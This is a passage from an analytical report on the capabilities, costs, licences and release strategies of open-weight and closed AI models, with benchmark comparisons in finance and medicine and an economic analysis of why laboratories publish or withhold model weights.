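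*Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Liu and colleagues, which found that closed models were generally better at identifying contract clauses and that open models would need fine-tuning to match them. Compressing the open models made their results worse, which matters to a firm that has to compress a model to run it on cheap hardware.

### Finance

Open-weight models come close to closed ones in investment research, at a much lower price. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 220 requests of the kind analysts handle, such as comparing what four power companies had said about demand. Finance professionals wrote 11,543 yes-or-no criteria for grading the answers. With the same software, the open-weight Kimi K3 met an average of 46.4% of the criteria at $0.90 per request, while the closed Claude Fable 5 met 49.2% at $4.06. Kimi K3 took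 about twice as long.

The software around a model affected scores more than the choice between these two. GPT-5.5 met 20.7% of the criteria with ordinary web search and 43.5% with open-source tools for reading company filings, looking up share prices and doing calculations. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve. The highest score, 56.0%, came from Samaya's own software, but Samaya ran the study and has an interest in that result. A small firm can build tools like these without changing a model's weights.

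The gap is wider where the work depends on one country's rules. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested models on 321 questions from six Japanese professional exams held in 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8%, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 83.4%. On the tax accountants' exam, Claude scored 79.4% and Kimi 48.1%. Kimi cost $0.145 per question, about a quarter of Claude's price.

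Most errors came from missing knowledge, and very few from arithmetic. When the models could search the web, the overall gap shrank to about four points. Sugiura and colleagues note that Kimi K3.1 Pro reportedly beats GPT-6 Astra on a leading test of coding agents, and suggest that open models have nearly caught up in the fields their developers prioritise. If so, open developers may neglect the same industries that closed laboratories do.

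Reading company reports requires less background knowledge. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested models and people on 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports from around the world. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88.4% correctly, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 83.5%, and people working without time pressure 82.8%. Kimi made up facts in only 0.13% of cases.

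The models' scores exclude questions where the search software failed to find the right passage. These failures caused 48.9% of all errors, so a firm might gain more from a better search system than from a better model. Political filters in Chinese models blocked 0.08% of attempts, sometimes for no clear reason. Refusals depended as much on the service used to reach a model as on the model itself.

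None of these finance studies fine-tuned an open-weight model for the test. *BizFinBench.v2* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did test models trained for finance, on 28,860 questions from users of real investment platforms. The best of these models, the 32-billion-parameter Dianjin-R1, scored 35.7%. Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3-32B, which is the same size, scored 41.3%, GPT-5 scored 61.5% and human experts scored 84.8%.

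### When does a new general model erase specialised training?

Bloomberg, which sells financial data, trained its own 50-billion-parameter model in 2023. Financial text made up 51% of the training data, or 363 billion tokens, according to *BloombergGPT* (2023). *FinGPT* (2023) estimated the computing cost at around $3 million and proposed adapting open models for less than $300 each time. A second paper with the same main title, *FinGPT* (2023), warned that fast-moving markets would soon make Bloomberg's model out of date.

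Investing in finance-specific models seemed worthwhile in 2023, when *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* described BloombergGPT as significantly better than existing models at financial tasks. But by 2026, Spörer was leaving finance-specific models out of his comparison because they no longer matched large general ones.

MedGemma's lead over general models has also mostly disappeared. Google built MedGemma on Gemma 3. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* compares its 27-billion-parameter version with the general Gemma 4 31B. MedGemma scored 63.3 on clinical cases and 57.7 on specialist exams, while Gemma 4 scored 75.9 and 75.5 without writing out its reasoning. MedGemma kept a small lead on clinicians' requests, 40.6 to 37.9. In the radiology test by Munim and colleagues, an untuned Gemma 4 31B scored 86.5%, the same as a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's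 smaller gpt-oss-20b.

Guo and colleagues attribute the finance models' poor results to training that relied mainly on public datasets and covered a narrow range of work, in some cases only customer-service questions. Developers of general models can use public datasets too, so a specialist developer gains little by training on them. A firm's private records are more likely to give it a lasting advantage.

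*Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* describes fine-tuning Mixtral 8×7B to write discharge notes in German for a Swiss hospital. In blinded assessments, physicians rated its notes higher than those of two larger open models without this training. The evidence is limited because the study covered only three kinds of case and included no closed model, and the physicians often disagreed in their ratings.

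A firm that switches models has to repeat its fine-tuning, as *ASDA* (2026) points out, but the examples and method can carry over. NAVER repeated its medical training on Qwen3.8-27B and raised the model's score on difficult health conversations from 35.6 to 50.1.

### Crops and languages with little commercial market

Some work attracts little commercial investment because few customers could pay for it. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language. The broadcaster uses a licence designed to keep the recordings with the communities that supplied them. Publishing all the data could undo that protection, so the case supports community control of a model more than unrestricted release.

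The app that East African farmers use to diagnose cassava disease has to run on a phone, so a frontier model such as Kimi K2.6, whose files take up 595 GB, wouldn't help them directly. Small models and published training methods are more useful here than the weights of a leading laboratory's best system. Mozilla's introduction presents both projects as successes but gives no figures for user numbers or accuracy.

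The evidence for smaller languages is better in medicine. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that several open models running locally could accurately answer questions about individual patients from their Finnish records. Some of the errors were clinically significant, however, and the researchers recommend using such systems only to support clinicians. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, a study of French-language records in Switzerland, notes that commercial services often conflict with data protection, but many hospitals lack the computers to run a large model themselves.

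### From a test score to a working product

Lawyers and auditors often work with very large files, which open-weight models handle less reliably than closed models. Mozilla cites a test in which models had to find several facts scattered through a million tokens of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%. Retrieval can reduce the problem if the search finds the right passages.

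Mozilla also reports that Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points in a comparison of professional work. By the usual formula, graders would prefer Claude's work about 63% of the time. That is a clear advantage, but a customer who pays a quarter of the price for Kimi K3 might accept the difference.

A single test score can also hide unreliable work. *CFAgentBench* (2026) gave open-weight models 40 tasks in construction finance and repeated each one five times. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded on 67% of single attempts but got only 38% of the tasks right all five times. If its failures had been spread randomly across tasks, it would have got about 14% right all five times, so the failures were concentrated in certain tasks. A firm could find those tasks in testing and give them to a person. The whole test cost between $0.78 and $2.98 per open model, while the same number of tokens would have cost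 $12 to $57 at Anthropic's prices.

Even an accurate product may save little time if somebody has to check everything it produces. The radiologists in Bonn saw great potential in having the model assign diagnostic codes to their cases, but after trying it, they reported that checking the codes was hardly quicker than looking them up.

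## Why do labs publish some models and keep others closed?

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but sells access to its stronger Gemini models. Meta and OpenAI also publish some models and keep their best ones closed. Nvidia gives models away and sells the chips that run them. Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. Labs often cite safety when they withhold a model, but the pattern also fits how each company makes money.

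### Weighing the gain against lost sales

A laboratory that publishes a model loses some paying customers, because they can run the model themselves or buy access from another company. As a purely commercial decision, release pays when

**B > s × m × Q + c**

- B is the gain to the company's other business, such as extra chip sales.
- Q is the number of tokens the company sells, counting all its models.
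- m is its margin on each token, meaning the price minus the cost of serving it.
- s is the share of those sales it loses because of this release.
- c is the cost of preparing the release, including safety tests and documentation.

Meta charges $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for its closed Muse Spark 1.1 model (Quartz, 2026). That averages $1.85 per million tokens if customers send four tokens for each one they receive. Suppose a laboratory sells 100 trillion tokens a year at that average price. It takes in $185 million and makes $92.5 million if half of that is margin. Preparing a release costs it $3 million.

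| What it releases | Share of sales lost (s) | Margin lost | Gain needed (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its best model, when no open model is as good | 40% | $37.0 million | $40.0 million |
| The same model, after a rival has published an equal one | 5% | $4.6 million | $7.6 million |
| A small model for personal computers | 2% | $1.9 million | $4.9 million |

The shares are invented, but they show why timing matters. If the release would bring in $20 million, the laboratory loses money by publishing before its rivals and makes money by publishing after them. Once a rival has released an equally good open model, customers who want to run their own model can already switch to it, so the laboratory's release costs it few additional sales. Releasing small or superseded models also costs few sales, because they can't replace the model that most customers are paying for.

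But waiting also reduces B, because developers who have already built on a rival's free model have less reason to adopt another. Releasing a model that nobody wants any more loses the laboratory no sales, but it also brings almost no benefit.

The inequality leaves out price cuts, which may cost the laboratory more than losing customers does. Suppose it keeps 95% of its sales but has to charge $0.20 less per million tokens because other companies now host the same model. The price cut costs it $19 million a year on top of the lost sales, so a $20 million gain no longer justifies the release.

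A lab that publishes its weights also loses data from customers who run the model on their own machines. Vercel lists a version of Muse Spark 1.2 that costs substantially less because the customer lets Meta train on the inputs and outputs, so Meta evidently values that data enough to give up revenue for it.

New companies have few sales to lose by publishing their models. The American start-ups Thinking Machines and Reflection have both chosen open weights for their models, Inkling and Beam.

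### A formal model of openness

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how open a developer should be when its customer can later move to a rival. Its economic model has three companies and two periods. An incumbent developer sells access to an AI model, and a "deployer", such as Cursor, adapts it into a product. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing model.

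The incumbent starts by setting a fee for each unit of use, either high or low, and a level of openness. Openness is a single number that combines access to the weights, documentation, tools, stable interfaces and the legal right to adapt the model. The analysis therefore separates openness from price, but it can't separate publishing weights from loosening a licence.

More openness makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer puts more work into its product and uses the model more. But some of what the incumbent publishes also makes the entrant's model cheaper to adapt later. Experience works in the incumbent's favour, because what the deployer learns about one model is assumed to be useless with another. If both developers charge the same fee in the second period, the deployer stays with the incumbent when

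**learning rate × first-period effort ≥ openness**

Xu and colleagues show that the incumbent's best strategy depends on the learning rate, which measures how much each unit of use lowers the cost of adapting the same model later. The table applies their formulas to the settings of one of their examples, where openness can range from 0 to 1.5.

| Learning rate | Strategy | Fee | Openness | Deployer's first-period effort | Second period |
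|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | "Harvest" | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Deployer switches |
| 0.20 | "Defend" | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Deployer stays |
| 0.26 | "Dominate" | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Deployer stays |

When learning is weak, keeping the customer would cost the incumbent too much, so it opens its model completely and charges a high fee while it can. When learning is moderate, it restricts openness to make switching harder. When learning is strong enough, it cuts the fee to encourage use, and the deployer then stays because of the experience it has gained, even though the model is fairly open. A small firm gets the best initial terms in this last case, but it also becomes the hardest customer for a rival to win.

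The best-known result is what Xu and colleagues call the openness trap. If a law forced the "Dominate" developer in the table to open its model completely, it would lose the deployer in the second period whatever it did. It would therefore raise its fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and the deployer's first-period effort would fall from 5.4 to 3.1. Total welfare (the companies' profits plus the benefit to users) would fall by about 3%.

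With these settings, however, the trap appears only at learning rates between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top 4% of the range the paper considers. At lower rates, forced openness raises welfare or leaves it unchanged. The trap can also disappear if the deployer can reuse its experience with a different model. DoorDash's estimates of its own switching times suggest the ability to reuse experience varies widely even within one company.

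In the paper's analysis, merging the developer with the deployer removes the fee between them but ties the product to one model. The merger raises their joint profit if learning is strong and can lower it if learning is weak. A subsidy for using models can backfire by prompting the developer to raise its fee. In one of the paper's examples, a subsidy of 0.5 per unit leads the developer to raise its fee to 2.5, so the deployer pays 2.0 per unit after the subsidy, compared with 0.8 without it. By the paper's formulas, this happens only at learning rates between about 0.180 and 0.187.

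Several assumptions limit what the model can explain: the two developers' AI models are about equally capable, the entrant's fee is fixed at the low level, and the deployer considers only its current profit. The developer earns only fees, so there is no B from chips or advertising. In the first period, only the incumbent sells access to its model, which is unrealistic for weights under a permissive licence because many providers can host them and compete on price.

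### Nvidia and the cloud companies

Nvidia sells few tokens, so it loses few sales by publishing a model. McGraw Hill's *Why AI's Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI* points out that cheap models also increase demand for Nvidia's chips. For a company that sells $200 billion of chips a year, a 0.1 per cent increase is worth $200 million in revenue. But Nvidia trains its Nemotron models mainly to publish them, so it should count training as part of the cost of release.

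Nvidia also publishes more than most companies. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models* that it releases a good amount of Nemotron's training data, though not all. A company that doesn't depend on selling its models has less reason to keep secret how it trains them.

Nvidia's models don't have to be the best, either. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 27.2 on JobBench, a test of AI agents, against 61.8 for Meta's Muse Spark Open, according to Meta's figures in Riley (2026), *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. A customer who prefers Meta's model still needs processors, but they may not be Nvidia's, because Meta has also optimised the model for chips from AMD, Apple and Intel. This may be one reason for Nvidia to publish its own models, which it can design to run best on its hardware.

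Cloud companies are in a similar position. McGraw Hill argues that Microsoft wants to be the place where customers choose between models, although it has invested heavily in closed ones. Amazon had its own open model, Ergo, by December 2026, as Lambert (2026) discusses in *Podcast #21*.

### Meta's path from Llama to Muse

Meta makes most of its money from advertising and had no paid model service to protect when it released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023 and Llama 2 to businesses that July. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 followed in 2024, and Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta licensed them royalty-free, with a limit on companies that had more than 700 million monthly users.

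According to McGraw Hill, Meta hoped in return for improvements from outside developers, influence over technical standards, and weaker competitors, since other companies would find it harder to charge for something Meta gave away. The plan depended on Llama being good enough for people to want it, but Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Llama had received a "middling reaction" from users and in independent rankings.

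| Date | Release | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, with Meta's first paid API |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at first |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| By October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open weights, limited commercial terms |

Muse Spark was Meta's first new model in a year and the first product of Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research group set up the year before, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta kept the model closed, though Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would later include open models. Lost sales alone can't explain the decision, because Meta didn't start charging for its models until July. It may have been protecting sales it expected to make, or it may have decided that Llama had brought in too little.

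Quartz reports that Zuckerberg described Meta's July prices as roughly a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models. From then on, releasing a model openly could cost Meta revenue, just as it could cost OpenAI.

Meta cautiously began publishing models again with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters. It trained Glimmer on data from its closed Muse Spark models, so it could share some of their ability without releasing them. Glimmer normally needs about 55 GB of memory, but SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta compressed it to under 20 GB, so it can run on a personal computer with one graphics card.

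When Meta released Glimmer, a small open model, Google and Alibaba already had open models of about the same size. In Meta's tests, Glimmer beat both Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on half of about two dozen benchmarks. A customer who wanted a small free model could have used one of those instead, so Meta probably lost very few sales by releasing Glimmer openly. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg used the launch to call for lower barriers to open models in the United States, so that American companies could compete better with Chinese ones.

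Meta gave away much more with Muse Spark Open, which came out on 15 October. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the model Meta launched in August. Meta added safety training before releasing the weights, because people who download them run the model without the protections built into Meta's own services.

Muse Spark Open was already a slightly older model when Meta released it, about two months after its launch as a paid service. By then, Meta had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). This is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their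 most powerful models secret.

The timing of Muse Spark Open's release fits the inequality. It scored 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, while Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 85, so programmers could already download a better coding model. Muse Spark Open was stronger at using tools, and its 89.2 on MCP-Atlas, where a model has to work out which of 220 tools to call, beat every competitor in Meta's comparison.

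Meta has a greater risk of losing paying customers among firms that avoid Chinese models. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) estimates that without Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. He says the two releases cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half. An American firm that had been paying for Muse Spark because it wouldn't use Kimi K3 could now stop paying. But the release also makes Meta's technology the obvious starting point for such firms, and Wang expects developers in China to use it too.

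Kitson suggests that European law may be another motive for publishing models, because the AI Act exempts some open models from documentation duties. The exemption covers only truly open-source models that pose no systemic risk, so it probably gives Meta little reason to release a model this large under a restricted licence.

### What the Muse licence means for a small firm

Meta released Muse Spark Open under a more restrictive licence than the permissive one it had used for Glimmer. According to Riley, a company needs a separate agreement with Meta if it sells the model as a hosted service and has had more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. Developers who adapt the model or include it in their own software pay nothing. Products built on the model must display the label "Built with Muse Spark Open", and the licence forbids military and critical infrastructure uses.

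| Firm | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Legal software company, $5 million revenue, model built into its product | Free, with the label |
| Insurer, $500 million revenue, uses the model internally | Free, because it doesn't sell hosting |
| Start-up, $3 million revenue, sells access to a medical version | Free until its revenue passes $20 million |
| Inference provider, $100 million revenue | Needs an agreement with Meta |
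| Small firm that makes control software for water companies | Probably can't use the model |

The threshold is irrelevant for most small firms. The ban on use in critical infrastructure may matter more, since it could exclude whole specialised industries regardless of company size. The label could also be a problem for a firm that makes software for other companies to sell under their own names.

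Meta might regard a firm's software as a hosted service if it mostly passes customers' requests to the model and returns the answers. The threshold also appears to count all of a company's revenue, so a consultancy that earns $30 million from other work might need an agreement before it sells any use of the model. A firm in either position should ask Meta before it builds anything.

Small firms that rent the model may still bear some of the cost. Meta lists Fireworks AI, Together AI and other companies as hosts, and any of them above the threshold needs Meta's agreement. Suppose a host charges $2 per million tokens and has to give Meta 15% of that ($0.30). (Both the price and the percentage are invented.) If the host passed all of this on, the firm that uses 30 million tokens a month would pay $9 more a month, and the agent start-up that uses 26 billion would pay $7,800 more.

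The clause protects Meta from large hosts, which could otherwise sell the same model for less than Meta's own API and force Meta to cut its price for everyone. Meta can refuse them permission or ask for a share of the revenue, while firms that build products can still use the weights for free. The clause also brings Meta closer to the developer in Xu and colleagues' analysis, who can be open and still have some control over the price of access.

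### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell so many tokens that even a small loss of customers is expensive. If a company earns $10 billion a year in margin from its models, a release that costs it 2% of sales has to bring in at least $200 million to break even.

OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, in two sizes of about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. These were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. By then, developers could already download DeepSeek R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, all listed on Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models. OpenAI launched the stronger GPT-5 two days later, which gave its paying customers a good reason to stay.

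The gain to OpenAI is less obvious. Some firms can't send data to an outside service, so OpenAI couldn't have sold them GPT-5 through its API anyway. If they use gpt-oss instead of a Chinese model, they learn OpenAI's formats and tools, and may later pay for a closed model when they need one. This motive is plausible, but there is little public evidence of how many firms have gone on to pay.

OpenAI has not released open models regularly. In October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models adapted from gpt-oss to classify harmful content. Lambert's October 2026 timeline includes no OpenAI model after the original gpt-oss. A small firm that wants a recent OpenAI model for general work therefore has to rent it.

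Google has published open models more regularly, but it keeps them small. The largest Gemma 4 model in the tests described above has 31 billion parameters, and it did worse than the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro in the radiology comparison. Gemma probably competes mainly with Google's cheapest closed models, which are likely to have the lowest margins. MedGemma, the medical version, also lets Google reach customers it can't serve well through Gemini's API, such as hospitals that need to work offline.

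Google can also make money from open models by renting out the computers that run them, which OpenAI can't do. A firm that starts with free Gemma weights may well end up paying Google for a server to run them. Google Cloud also offers Muse Spark Open, even though that model competes with Gemini.

Anthropic has the weakest commercial reason to publish its models. It doesn't sell chips or advertising, and Menlo Ventures estimates that it already receives more than half of companies' spending on model APIs. Keeping its weights private also helps it maintain its prices, because no independent host can offer the same models for less.

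Amodei objects to open weights on safety grounds, but keeping Claude's weights closed also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, so the company's behaviour doesn't show which reason matters more. Anthropic does publish things that make Claude more useful. In 2024 it released the Model Context Protocol, a free standard for connecting models to other software, which many of its competitors have adopted. People who use the standard still need a model, and they can buy access to Claude from Anthropic.

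### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

Chinese laboratories also sell access to their models, yet they publish much stronger ones than OpenAI or Google does. One reason is that many foreign companies would never send their data to a service in China. Alibaba earns nothing directly from Airbnb's use of Qwen, for example, but it probably hasn't lost a sale. For such customers, s is low even for a laboratory's best model.

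Publication also makes the laboratories known abroad, as Cursor's all-Chinese shortlist for Composer 2 showed. Beyond that, the companies' interests differ.

Alibaba is a cloud company, so its position is similar to Google's. It publishes Qwen models and charges customers to run them on Alibaba Cloud. Xu and colleagues use Alibaba as their main real-world example and cite a count of more than 150,000 adapted versions of Qwen on Hugging Face by August 2026. Developers who know how to adapt Qwen are more likely to choose the next Qwen, and some will rent Alibaba's computers. But Alibaba kept its largest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, closed, although Reuters includes the later Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open-weight models.

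DeepSeek has no cloud business to support. It grew out of a hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that open source was more of a cultural choice than a commercial one and helped the company attract talented people. Attracting them also helps the business, because laboratories compete for a small number of researchers who like to see others use their work. DeepSeek's price rise of August 2026 suggests that it has become more commercial since the interview.

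Moonshot depends more directly on selling models. Publishing Kimi K2.5 helped bring it a commercial partnership with Cursor, but it has since tightened its terms. IntuitionLabs reports that the Kimi K2 licence required only a credit from companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Under the Kimi K3 licence, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months, a twelfth of the earlier revenue threshold.

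The K3 condition is close to Meta's and doesn't apply to a firm that uses the model internally. Moonshot now has more sales to protect, since Kimi K3 was one of the two models behind the growth in open-weight spending on Vercel in July 2026. If Chinese laboratories keep winning paying foreign customers, they will have more to lose each time they publish a leading model and may start to hold back their best ones, as Meta does.

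## What would the release of older models give smaller firms?

Laboratories that keep their best models closed, as Meta now does, could still publish the ones they have replaced. For a firm starting a new product, an older model is useful only if it does the job better than the best open-weight model that costs the same to run. Most older models would not, because open-weight models usually match a closed model's overall ability in less than a year, and a closed model may be nearly two years old when its developer retires it. Older models would mainly help firms whose products already depend on them, and firms doing kinds of work at which open-weight models are still unusually weak.

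The comparison should use running costs, because a closed model's price includes its developer's profit. If the developer published the weights under a permissive licence, competition between inference providers would remove most of that profit. The providers would still pay for memory and processors, so a large old model can cost more to run than a smaller new one even when both are free to download.

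### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. It combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model then available, finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better, and averages those intervals. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the comparisons. This rule is lenient, and the lag would be six months if Epoch instead required the open model's main estimate to be higher.

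Mozilla gets 4.4 months from a simplified calculation with data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. In Mozilla's calculation, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, which can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can:

**lag = doubling time × log₂(task-length ratio) = 5.5 × 0.8 = 4.4 months**

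Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on this measure, so a model 4.4 months behind it would reach about seven. Mozilla also reports that open models are improving faster than closed ones, doubling every 3.9 months. Epoch's figures don't show open models catching up, since the average lag was three months from 2023 to October 2025 and four months in 2026.

According to 凤凰网, Hugging Face's range of two to five months comes from AI World, a leaderboard that combines several tests. The range is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open model reaching a similar one.

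The answer also depends on when the lag between open and closed models is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between each major open release and the first closed model that had scored at least as high on an Artificial Analysis index. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

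Open models lag further behind on benchmarks whose questions are kept private. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Epoch says its own estimate of the lag could be too low because developers of open models may train harder for the public benchmarks.

Open models also take longer to match some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven in working out how to assemble furniture from photographs. Britain's government AI safety institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The gap is especially large on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6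 Astra scored 63% on it, while the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and most other open models scored under 10%.

### How soon does a closed model lose its lead?

A closed model that was the best in the world at launch keeps an advantage after its weights come out for roughly this long:

**months of advantage = capability lag − age at release**

If open models lag the frontier by four months, a frontier model released openly one month after launch would lead other open models for three months. If the developer waited a year, other open models would have matched it eight months before its release.

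Waits for individual models vary a good deal around the average. The table uses Epoch's scores to pair each of four OpenAI models with an open-weight model that scored higher. The waits are upper limits, since another open model may have done so sooner.

| Closed model | Launch | Score | Open-weight model that passed it | Release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (updated version) | November 2024 | 129.4 | DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | December 2024 | 1 month |
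| o3 | April 2025 | 147.3 | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | January 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | April 2026 | 8 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.7 | GLM-5.1, 149.9 | April 2026 | 5 months |

A difference of one or two points is well within the margin of error. For comparison, about eight points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. If OpenAI had published each of these models after a year, a free model with a higher overall score would already have been available. If it had published o3 and GPT-5 after six months, each might have led the open models for two or three months.

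Firms that won't use Chinese models wait longer. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in early December 2026, was by Raschka's count 175 days behind when it came out. An American closed model published four months after its release would therefore have put these firms about two months ahead of where Ergo put them.

None of these lags reflects hardware requirements. The first open model to match a closed one may be too large for a small firm to run, but smaller ones follow. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A year-old frontier model that needs a rack of processors may therefore compete with a free one that runs on a desktop computer.

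### What happened with Grok?

xAI, the company now called SpaceXAI, is the clearest example of a laboratory that publishes its older models. It released the weights of Grok 1, with 314 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence in March 2024. In August 2025 it published Grok 2.5, which Elon Musk called "our best model last year", according to People Matters.

Grok 2.5 was a poor choice for a small firm even when it came out. It has 268 billion parameters, according to Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months*, and the files take up about 500 GB. Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* gives the minimum hardware as eight processors with 40 GB of memory each. Their combined 320 GB can't hold the full files, so the model would have to run in compressed form.

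OpenAI had published gpt-oss-120b less than three weeks before Grok 2.5's open release. At 4 bits per weight, gpt-oss-120b needs about 59 GB of memory and fits on one 80 GB processor, while Grok 2.5 needs 134 GB and at least two processors. Grok 2.5 would therefore cost about twice as much to run, and it was almost certainly less capable. GPT-4o, a rival from the same generation, scores 129.4 on Epoch's index. If Grok 2.5 was about as good, it would be 11 points behind gpt-oss-120b, 16 behind the version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B released that July, and 22 behind Kimi K2.6, from April 2026.

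Grok 2.5's licence was also more restrictive than gpt-oss-120b's. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that Grok 2.5 was free for research and non-commercial projects, that businesses had to follow xAI's guidelines, and that nobody could use it to develop or train other large AI models. (Beebom describes the licence simply as non-commercial.) The ban on training other models would rule out using Grok 2.5 as a teacher for distillation, one of the better uses for a large model that is expensive to run.

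Musk also said in August 2025 that xAI would open-source Grok 3 in about six months. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that he answered "Yes" when asked about it in February 2026. xAI appears not to have done so by early December 2026.

Even if Grok 3 had been released openly on time, it would not have been the leading open model. It was a year old in February 2026, and even its successor, Grok 4, scores 147.4 on Epoch's index, slightly below the 148.2 of Kimi K2.5, released in January. A firm that had delayed a project to wait for Grok 3 would have lost time without getting a better model.

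### The campaign to publish GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 21 months after launching it, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition, disputes that figure as a measure of demand because ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 models automatically and free users could not select GPT-4o at all. The objection is reasonable, since the figure counts people who deliberately chose the model, and more might have used it if it had been the default. Even 0.1% of 100 million users would be 100,000 people.

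Campaigners want different things. The petition *OpenAI: Preserve Legacy GPT Models by Open-Sourcing GPT-4o and GPT-5.1* asks for the final versions of both models under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0. *Save GPT-4o* proposes a non-commercial research licence, which would be no use to a business. The #keep4o community asks OpenAI to release text-only weights for GPT-4o and restore the model in ChatGPT.

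The petitions have attracted modest support. *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (Damore, 2026) reported 1,234 signatures for one of them the day after the model's removal.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the request for weights. Damore's petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, says the company has not explained what prevents a release. Willison records that a year before the campaign, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was asked a general question about publishing weights. Altman said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", but that not all his colleagues agreed and it wasn't the highest priority. OpenAI then published gpt-oss, a new pair of models. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* lists GPT-2, the speech recogniser Whisper and CLIP, which matches images with text, among the company's earlier open releases. None of those was a model retired from ChatGPT.

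Releasing GPT-4o's weights would add little general ability to what firms can already download. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* also finds that DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, with combined scores on four benchmarks of 94.1 for DeepSeek and 95.5 for GPT-4o. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, firms had been able to download a model about as good for 14 months. Firms that wanted an American model already had gpt-oss-120b, which scores 11 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch's index.

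GPT-4o might also cost more to run. The campaigners guess that it has 200 billion to 500 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it would need 100 to 250 GB of memory, or two to four 80 GB processors.

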